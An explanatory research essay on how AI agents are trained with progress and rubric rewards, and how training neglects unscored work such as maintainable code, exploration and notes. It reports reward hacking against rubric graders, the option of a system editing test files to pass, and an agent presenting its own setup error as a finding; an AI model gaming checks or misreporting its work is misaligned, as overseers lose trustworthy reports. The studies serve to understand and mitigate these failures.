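For a post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the firms that build training tasks for them. Automatic tests or a language model with a list of criteria typically score these tasks, and they usually judge the finished attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on final results alone. It infers from OpenAI's published research that OpenAI also scored individual reasoning steps for its o1 and o3 models, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them.

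Progress scores have become more common as tasks have grown longer, because a system often fails every attempt at a long task. When all the attempts in a group earn zero, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. If the system succeeds with probability p and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. Hu and colleagues calculate this as 66 percent when p is 0.05 and 92 percent when p is 0.01.

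Developers obtain the scores in several ways:

- *Rerunning the final checks.* Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, run the checks that decide success after every turn and reward the change in the share that pass.
- *Comparing the work with a hidden answer key.* Hu and colleagues generate each task from a complete, correct solution, damage the files and give them to the system to repair. The solution contains every correct intermediate state, so a program can score the system's files after each turn.
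- *Asking a model to judge each step.* *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds a judge's score for each turn to the reward for the outcome. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose model without training it as a judge, and cites evidence that trained judges do worse than such models on unfamiliar kinds of problem.
- *Asking a model to write the scoring program.* In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model divides the task into parts and writes a progress function for each, which training then uses as a potential.
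- *Using the system's own judgement.* In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the system reviews its finished attempts, knowing how they ended, and estimates how much progress each step made.

Accurate step scores require expert knowledge of the task, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward gives the system something new to exploit. Tests and answer keys are harder to game than a model's opinion, but they measure only the kinds of progress they were written to check.

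### Do these scores penalise exploration?

In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to move a wake-up alarm and switch off the other alarms. Reading the list of alarms, which resembles exploration, changes nothing and so earns no progress reward, while each correct change earns some. If training credited each turn only with its own reward, the assistant would have no reason to read the list. Ma and colleagues instead credit each turn with all the progress made from that turn onward, plus the reward for success. Reading the list then receives the same credit as the correct change that follows it.

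They tested how much this depends on the horizon by training models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. Without discounting, the models completed 72, 78 and 79 percent of the standard test tasks, from smallest to largest. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the models completed 68, 68 and 65 percent. Discounting gives early turns less credit in longer attempts, which teaches the model to use fewer turns. Completion rates fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need the extra steps. This is the best direct evidence that a shorter horizon makes a system skip useful work, although the skipped steps were not necessarily exploration or tool-building.

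*SWE-MILE* (2026) gives software-writing systems some direct credit for searching. They earn progress the first time they open a relevant file, but nothing for opening it again. Part of the reward for later progress also goes to earlier steps, so a correct edit rewards the search that located the code. The method still depends on the designer knowing which files are relevant.

Rewarding the level of progress instead of the change creates a different problem. A system that has finished 90 percent of a job and earns 0.9 for each turn it stays there gains by delaying the end. Hu and colleagues trained a small model this way. Its average score matched that of a model trained on changes in progress (both 0.29, against 0.25 for training on final success alone), but it took longer over its attempts and more often ran out of room before submitting its work. The benchmark has few tasks, so the differences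 in scores are less informative than the change in behaviour.

Their preferred reward is 1 for success plus 0.25 times the progress shown by the final state of the files. It departs from the 1999 theorem by keeping the potential of the final state instead of setting it to zero, so that failed attempts can receive different rewards. A successful attempt always earns more than a failed one, but a strategy that sometimes succeeds can earn less on average than one that never does. Suppose an unfamiliar method succeeds 10 percent of the time and otherwise leaves nothing usable, while a familiar method always stops at 80 percent of the job. The unfamiliar method earns 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on average and the familiar one earns 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Training on final success alone would favour the unfamiliar method, so the progress score discourages exploration here even though every step of the job counts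 towards it. Hu and colleagues analyse when such reversals occur. A smaller weight on progress makes them rarer, and reducing the weight to zero late in training removes them if the system still tries the unfamiliar method by then.

### Value that falls outside the task

None of these changes to the horizon makes up for a missing measure. In Hu and colleagues' scheme, two attempts that end with the same files earn the same reward, which is sensible if only the files matter. But a system that writes a reusable script earns nothing for it unless the answer key includes the script or the script improves the files. One researcher told Barber and Denain that scoring is harder because many solutions can pass a project's tests while some make better engineering trade-offs.

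A designer can sometimes reward work whose benefit comes later by extending the task to include that benefit. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for tools that are small programs. The model writes a tool from a few example questions, then has to use it to answer a new question, seeing only a short description of what the tool does. A confusing or broken tool therefore lowers the reward. The measure covers reuse on questions of the same category, which is the easiest kind of later use to anticipate.

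Notes are harder to credit in this way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that the credit a system deserves for saving something to memory depends on the later step that uses it. If no later step in training needs the note, the system gets no credit for it, even if the note would have saved a user hours the following month.

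## Do trained AI models neglect what their scores leave out?

The multitask model predicts that a system trained mainly to pass tests will do too little of whatever the tests miss. Poor performance on unscored work is not enough to confirm this, because that work may be harder. For example, writing a program that another engineer can extend later takes foresight as well as correctness, and a system might fail at it whichever score its developer had used.

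The best evidence comes from training the same system on different scores and comparing the results. Developers rarely publish such experiments on their leading models, so most of the evidence is less direct. An easier check is to ask a system explicitly for the missing quality. If the quality improves sharply, the system could already produce it but did not by default. Comparing systems that do equally well on tests also helps, because a large difference in their unscored work is hard to explain by general ability.

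### Code that passes its tests

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff also asked whether a project could accept the work as it stood, which required adequate tests, documentation, tidy formatting and code that others could maintain. They concluded that automatic scoring overestimated what the system could do.

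In a larger comparison, METR (2026) hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. About nine in ten of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

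Maintainers disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so that a rate of 34 percent counted as 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

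Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed the kind of error they were meant to catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is closer to neglecting a quality that isn't scored.

Code quality nevertheless improved from one version to the next. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its changes failed on code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the Anthropic models, but its code quality was much worse. This difference is easier to explain by how the companies trained their models than by how hard it is to write tidy code.

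METR also estimated that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is fragile, because among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year and could easily be zero.

METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks have appeared in training material. Contamination raises test scores, but a model that remembered the original human fix would probably satisfy the maintainers too, so contamination could widen or narrow the gap.

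### Code that has to be extended

A maintainer judges a change on the day it arrives, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an AI agent has to keep building on its own code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests.

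In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. The second stage adds two more languages, and the fifth adds another three. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first stage has to rewrite much of it later. Keeping the language-specific parts separate takes a little more work at first and much less afterwards. Good structure is an investment, but it earns no credit in the first stage's tests.

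Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job, and its complexity is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Functions with more than ten paths count as overcomplicated. For example, one function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined complexity of 200. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

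None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best of them, passed every test at 14.8 percent of stages. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of overcomplicated functions grew from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects.

| | AI agents | Open-source projects |
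|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth figures are harder to interpret than the averages because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while an open-source project's step is the interval between two sampled changes. The agents were also writing small new programs, whereas many of the projects had lasted for years and had several maintainers.

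Orlanski and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by telling three OpenAI models which wasteful patterns to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, compared with averages of 0.34 and 0.19 for the open-source projects. On these measures, the model could write code about as clean as people's when told to. Its default code was worse because it did not try to write cleaner code, which is what neglect means in the multitask model.

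The instructions did not stop the decline from stage to stage, except in GPT-5.4. The other models started with cleaner code, which then deteriorated at about the usual rate. A list of bad patterns helps with each line of code, but choosing a structure that will suit unknown future requirements is a different skill. The difficulty of that work may explain the failures there better than neglect does.

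The instructions that produced cleaner code also made the models cost 11 to 25 percent more to run. With them, GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 18 of the 196 stages, down from 29. Of the other two models, one lost three stages and the other lost none. These losses are what one would expect if tidiness and correctness compete for the same effort, although only GPT-5.5 lost much.

Differences between companies again suggest that training matters. Erosion fell from 0.73 in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 in GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's Opus models it rose from 0.70 in version 4.5 to 0.76 in version 4.7, while the share of stages they passed barely changed. METR's maintainers had ranked earlier models the other way, with Anthropic's ahead on quality. If greater capability alone made clean code easier, both companies' models should have improved. Both companies have since released much stronger models,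 which may behave differently.

### Does training on correct answers narrow the search?

Training on correct answers usually credits each attempt separately, so an attempt earns nothing for differing from the others, and variety goes unscored too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examines this by comparing language models before and after training on checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given many attempts.

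Suppose there are ten problems and the original model has a 10 percent chance of solving each one on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 80 percent on six of the problems but removes the unusual approaches that the other four require. With one attempt at each problem, the average number solved rises from 1 to 4.8. With fifty attempts at each, the original model solves 9.9 on average and the trained one only 6. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants a quick answer but worse for people who can make many attempts at a hard problem, as researchers often can.

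The narrowing is not inevitable. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wide mix of tasks and with safeguards that kept its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model solved problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

These comparisons deserve more weight than most of the other evidence because they hold the starting model fixed and change the training. The experiments on progress scores have the same advantage, and they show that how much a system explores depends on what its training rewards. Discounting led Ma and colleagues' models to skip useful steps, while a fixed score for each step led the video-editing systems to keep gathering evidence without finishing.

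Evidence about scientific ideas is less clear. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. Models that answer directly produced a narrow set of ideas. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. Developers usually train that skill on checkable answers, so if such training simply narrowed a model's ideas, we would expect the opposite result. However, reasoning models also write much more before they answer, which may explain their wider range.

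No model of either kind spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that a suspected effect does not exist, though scientists do so more readily. Training might be responsible, since readers seldom like a claim that nothing happens, but another possible cause is that the published papers models learn from also favour positive findings.

Another problem with the ratings is that scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Evans reports that a reward model trained on these ratings matched the scientists' judgement up to 27 percent better than leading AI models did. Training a system with this reward model would probably discourage unusual ideas, however accurately the model captured the scientists' taste. George Baker's distinction applies because a precise measure of what reviewers like does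 not necessarily measure what advances a field.

### Exploring when the score depends on it

AI systems can now explore very well in some settings. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment, where it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At launch, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent.

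By the autumn, the results were very different. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives its score as 99.9 percent and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who credits the model with being better at exploring unfamiliar environments. The model used its moves more efficiently than the human benchmark on 96 percent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

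The software company MindStudio describes the adaptation as keeping the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as OpenAI's own products may normally do. Exploring helps a system little if it loses what it learned two moves earlier. The 30-point difference therefore probably has more to do with memory than with the model's tendency to explore.

These scores show that systems trained by reward can explore. They are much weaker evidence about whether such systems neglect exploration, because a system cannot succeed in ARC-AGI-3 without exploring. The lemonade sellers on the exploration contract were in the same position, since their later pay depended on what they had learned. The multitask model predicts neglect where exploring takes effort and the score would be just as high without it. A research project with a presentable first result is a better place to look for that neglect.

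### Research with no obvious stopping point

Epoch AI gave models this kind of work when it tested whether they could do its employees' jobs. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they set for one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

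The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An AI system that can find faults in large programs could presumably have traced the missing answers to its own setting, so its failure to check seems closer to neglect than to inability. However, Epoch did not test whether a reminder would have helped.

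In a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could help explain why they relied on first attempts, since a model that overrates its first draft is less likely to revise it.

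GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent in this round, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ widely on work that benchmarks do not capture. The two companies may have trained their models on different mixtures of work, or Epoch's tasks may happen to suit one model's style. Part of the gap may also arise because developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, a practice that Hong and colleagues at Epoch compare to teaching a high-school student to the SAT, the American college admissions test.

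In another test, the models did poorly even though exploration affected the score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best technique achieved 15 percent of the improvement that the human one did. They had reason to explore, so the result suggests that inventing a method is hard for them, whatever habits they learned in training.

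*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a larger project, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents chose their own experiments within broad topics, wrote papers and reviewed one another's work. They were reliable at finding mistakes when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. A mistake in a calculation is easy to confirm and so easy to reward in training, whereas the value of a new idea may take years to appear. The pattern fits the multitask model, but reward training may not be the cause, since many people also find it easier to criticise a paper than to have an original idea.

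### Notes, records and lessons for next time

There is the least evidence about work of lasting value. METR counted missing documentation and missing tests as defects in its 2025 comparison, but in its 2026 comparison it told maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had instructed the models to write them. In SlopCodeBench, only the agent's working folder carries over from one stage to the next. An agent could leave notes there for the next stage, but Orlanski and colleagues measured only the program and the quality of its code.

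The 936 agents did better than a simple prediction of neglect would suggest. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them, a tedious kind of record-keeping that human scientists often skip. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before the papers came out, though nobody had required them to.

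Two features of the project may have encouraged this. Other agents read and reviewed each paper, so poor records were likely to be noticed, much as the envelope packers took more care when they suspected someone was checking. The records were also useful within the project, as notes are on any job long enough for their author to need them again. Neither feature is present when a system does a single job for a stranger and never returns to it.

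An agent can also invest in itself by learning from one attempt what to do in the next. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and found that they struggled to. Models have improved quickly at other games, but through developers' work on successive models rather than through a model's own accumulated experience. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty.

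Systems may do poorly on EBR-bench because they were trained on separate jobs. If each job ends with its own reward, training doesn't reward a system for carrying lessons to the next, just as the reward for a single job didn't encourage building the tool that would have helped with twenty more. But learning from a few games is also technically difficult for a system whose internal settings are fixed after training, because it has to keep everything it learns as text. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by training one copy of a system on single jobs and another on series of jobs in which earlier notes help with later work, then comparing their notes.

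### Is unscored work getting worse?

These findings do not mean that models are becoming worse at work that is hard to score. METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

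Models still do poorly on some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate analysis of several measures of AI progress, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and training by reward works best. It warns that other work may not have sped up similarly.

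AI models can improve substantially in absolute terms on unscored quality, as they have in freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concerns the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. No program can score an animation as it can a piece of software. People compare each AI system's work with a paid professional's and count the project as automated only if the system's work is at least as good. The highest automation rate has risen from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent.

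This progress is compatible with the multitask model. Training on tests can make a system more capable in general, so its unscored work can improve while still receiving too small a share of its effort. Developers may also have begun to reward qualities that older tests missed. If so, part of the improvement is in work that is now scored.

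## Which remedies does the model suggest, and do they carry over to AI training?

When pay for one task draws effort away from another, the principal can lower the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also consider measuring more, dividing the work differently, forbidding some activities and changing who receives the later returns. AI developers have rough equivalents of all these remedies, but some work on people for reasons that do not apply to AI systems.

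### Weaker incentives

A lower α protects unmeasured work because people do some of that work without being paid for it. A teacher who cares about teaching reasoning, for example, still cares about it after the school authority withdraws a bonus for basic skills.

A language model has no such motive, only the habits of explaining, checking and warning that it learned in earlier training. If training on a new score overwrites those habits, the developer has to go back to an earlier copy to recover them. To preserve more of them, developers can stop training early or add a *KL penalty*, a deduction that grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before the new training.

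*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions. A second model judged each answer against a checklist, and the reward was the share of criteria satisfied. Training raised the model's score on criteria of this kind ("coverage") from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians ("appropriateness") fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion was whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning, which brought both scores back towards their starting values.

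Stopping early helps if quality rises before it falls. In a retrained version of the medical model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so there was no good early stopping point for that quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a more favourable pattern when a weak model did the grading. The trained model's score on an outside medical benchmark rose until step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. The training score kept rising, so it did not reveal the decline. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a stopping rule needs evidence about quality that the training score cannot provide.

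Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measure how probable those answers are for the same model without the checklist. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the highest scores from a panel of three stronger models, which used the same checklist. With a strong grader, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model. The signal can therefore show when a model has begun to exploit a grader's mistakes, but not when it is neglecting something the checklist omits.

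Lighter training has other limits. *MONA* notes that a KL penalty measures how different the new behaviour is, which has no direct connection to how harmful it is. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a more selective method that keeps training updates close to a trusted direction of change, but this delays reward hacking without removing its cause. Training less on the score also cannot preserve habits such as building tools or keeping notes if earlier training never taught them.

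A developer can also improve the unrewarded work directly. In the medical experiment, a model trained to imitate example answers, without a score, reached an appropriateness of 66.3 but lost 5.1 points on a test of graduate-level science questions. Imitation can only teach habits that the examples contain.

### Better measurement

If the principal can measure the neglected task, it can pay for both. In the worked example, paying on perfect measures of both tasks brought four times the gain of the best bonus on one task. Developers try to extend measurement to work that no program can check with *rubrics*, which are checklists of written criteria. The usual reward is the total weight of the criteria the grader judges to be met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

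Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader agreed with their three-member panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92 percent of both. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly satisfied criteria, as judged by the grader, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Typical grading errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement, treating an implied claim as stated, and accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic.

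A better grader reduces this problem a good deal, but it does not help with qualities the criteria leave out. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same models judged without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something. Such criteria are easy to write, whereas nobody can list every way in which an answer might be misleading or bloated.

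*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to adding up points across criteria. Suppose a checklist has five criteria worth 20 points each, one of which is the decision to send the patient to hospital. An answer that gives only the correct decision earns 20 points, while one that misses it but includes four easy reminders, such as to drink plenty of water, earns 80. Each criterion is in effect a piece rate, and the model learns to meet the easy ones. When the trained model received the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

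The incentive was visible before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to the untrained model's answers, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

If the reward instead requires a response to meet all the criteria in a group, the reminders earn nothing unless the decision is also right. A system that already gives the reminders then gains all 100 points by getting the decision right. The table compares several versions of the reward for the medical model.

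| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that void a group | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shorter answers recover almost none. Even with grouping, the trained model is still well below the untrained one in appropriateness, because the reward adds up the groups and extra material can still raise the total. Training on added-up criteria lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing, and the experiment does not show why. In both studies, language models rather than doctors judged the answers, although Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about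 as well as experts agree with one another.

Other developers change the criteria during training so that the system has no fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at every step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts, on the grounds that random removal leaves them in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) has a language model periodically read the system's attempts and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone eventually worsened results on outside tests, and the penalties allowed useful training to continue for longer. The penalties can cover only habits that the language model recognises as bad.

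Written criteria are least helpful for investment. A criterion can require an agent to leave notes for the next engineer, and a grader can confirm that the notes exist, but the grader can't check whether they save anyone time, because that depends on later work. By analogy with the medical reminders, such a criterion would probably lead agents to write notes that look useful and take little effort.

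### Separate jobs

If two tasks compete for one worker's attention, the principal can assign them to different workers. In the earlier bakery example, the baker gets a fixed wage because a baker on a piece rate would stop caring for the oven, and splits one unit of effort between the two tasks. Two such bakers sharing one oven together supply one unit of each task, and the surplus is 4. If one baker instead only looks after the oven on a fixed wage while the other only bakes and receives an α of 1, the oven gets the same care, baking rises to 1.75 units, and the surplus rises to 4.36.

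Holmström and Milgrom develop this into a theory of job design for two identical workers and many small tasks. According to their Proposition 5, the two should never share responsibility for a task, because each would then need a bonus on it and bear the risk of its noisy measure. Suppose two workers share two tasks, each with a measurement variance of 1, and that the bonus rate α is 0.5 and risk aversion r is 1. Each worker bears a risk premium of ⅛ on each task, for a total of ½. If each instead takes one whole task, with the same hours and bonus rate, the total premium falls to ¼.

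According to Proposition 6, one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, after allowing for how much time each task takes. The risk premium rises with the square of the incentive rate α, so the worker with the weaker incentive should get the tasks with the noisiest measures. Under Proposition 7, that worker should also have the less strenuous job, even though the two workers start out identical. Holmström and Milgrom regard this as a first attempt. They assume that the principal can divide work however it likes, but a worker who makes a part also determines its quality, so the principal can't give those two tasks to different people.

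In AI training, the natural version would be to train one copy of a model to explore or build tools and another to carry out tasks. The argument from risk does not carry over, because nobody has to compensate a model for noise in its reward. There is still a weaker argument for giving each copy sole responsibility for its task, since a copy that shares its reward with another learns from a score that also reflects the other's luck and mistakes. The benefit of keeping attention on each task also carries over, because each copy has its own token budget.

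The closest theory comes from Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan. In their setup, a designer can ask several copies of one model for different things and combine the outputs. Some mixtures of characteristics are impossible to get with a single reward, but copies with different rewards can each supply part of one. The researchers prove that combining outputs helps only if it does at least one of three things: brings together characteristics from different copies, produces something no copy could have produced alone, or moves away from a limit that each copy had reached. In their example, language models compile reading lists. The designer wants a particular balance of topics but can only ask for broader topics, so it gives the copies different requests and merges their lists.

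Those copies differ in their prompts, not their training, and neither job is exploration. A direct test would train an explorer and an executor separately and compare them with one model trained on both jobs, using the same total computing time. The explorer's reward would be difficult to design. A fixed wage works for the baker who tends the oven because the baker already knows and accepts the job, but an explorer trained without a reward would keep the habits it started with. Rewarding it for the executor's later success would require measuring a delayed benefit, which was the original problem.

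### Limits on competing activities

An employer can also protect one task by forbidding another. Holmström and Milgrom consider employees who can do personal business at work, such as phone calls. The employer can ban an activity but cannot limit it to, say, 2 percent of the day. If the employer allows it, employees spend time on it until another minute is worth no more to them than α, the pay they lose for each minute they don't work.

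Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the firm, and t hours of personal business are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the employee. With an α of 0.9, the employee spends 0.6 hours on personal business. The employee gains 0.72 and the firm loses 0.6, so together they are better off if the firm allows it. With an α of 0.2, the employee spends 1.3 hours on it, gaining about 1.1 while the firm loses 1.3, so the firm should ban it.

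Under Proposition 3, the principal should allow an activity only if its average value per hour, over the time the agent would spend on it, exceeds the value of an hour's work. Stronger incentives therefore go with greater freedom. Even a valuable activity may be worth banning if people would spend far too long on it. Under Proposition 4, noisier measures lead to weaker incentives (a lower α) and so to more bans. Holmström and Milgrom offer this as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

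A ban is especially useful against manipulation, which has no value to anyone. In the earlier example where the measure counts real work and manipulation equally, the best contract captured half of the possible surplus. If the principal could make manipulation impossible, an α of 1 would capture all of it. Similarly, a developer can make the test files read-only so a system cannot pass by editing them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty for unusual behaviour.

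Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a scheme closer to Proposition 3 for personal AI assistants that work for one user over a long period. The assistant would get more tools and larger computing budgets as its checked results improved. In 240 runs with real models, promises and encouragement in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, but larger computing budgets raised success on the hardest type of task from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su tested the wider scheme only in simulation, where gaming fell from 33 to 11.5 percent. The simulated assistants respond to incentives by design, so this does not show that real ones would.

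Bans fail when there are too many ways to reach the same result. *MONA* gives the example of stopping an agent from fully deleting a file, which is sensible but leaves countless other actions open, and a safe set of actions is hard to define outside simple environments. Holmström and Milgrom assume for simplicity that the forbidden activities benefit only the agent, but bans can also block useful investment. For example, a rule that a software agent may change only the files named in its task prevents careless edits, but it also prevents the agent from writing a tool that would help with later tasks. Bans also don't help when both competing activities are useful, such as passing tests and writing maintainable code.

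### Later and broader payoffs

Delayed pay can reward investment directly, as the exploration contract did for the lemonade sellers. The equivalent for an AI system is to train on the total reward over several jobs or attempts. In the earlier example of a five-step job, a system trained on single jobs never built the tool. If it trains on pairs of jobs and can keep the tool for the second, building it earns 12 units (4.5 and then 7.5), compared with 10 for not building it.

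Rewarding several attempts together can also encourage variety. Suppose method A solves 60 percent of problems, and method B solves another 25 percent that A cannot. If each attempt earns its own reward, training favours A every time. If the system gets two attempts and earns a reward when either succeeds, trying A and then B solves 85 percent of problems, compared with 60 percent for trying A twice.

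These schemes need far more computing per unit of reward, since the system must finish a whole series of jobs before it receives a total. The later jobs also have to resemble the ones that will benefit in practice. Training on pairs of jobs does not reward building a tool that takes twenty jobs to save more work than it took to build. Adding up scores over more jobs also does not correct errors in the scoring. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small game-like environments and found that they collected high visible reward while doing poorly on a hidden safety objective. It concludes that better exploration and credit for earlier steps may not be enough to solve this.

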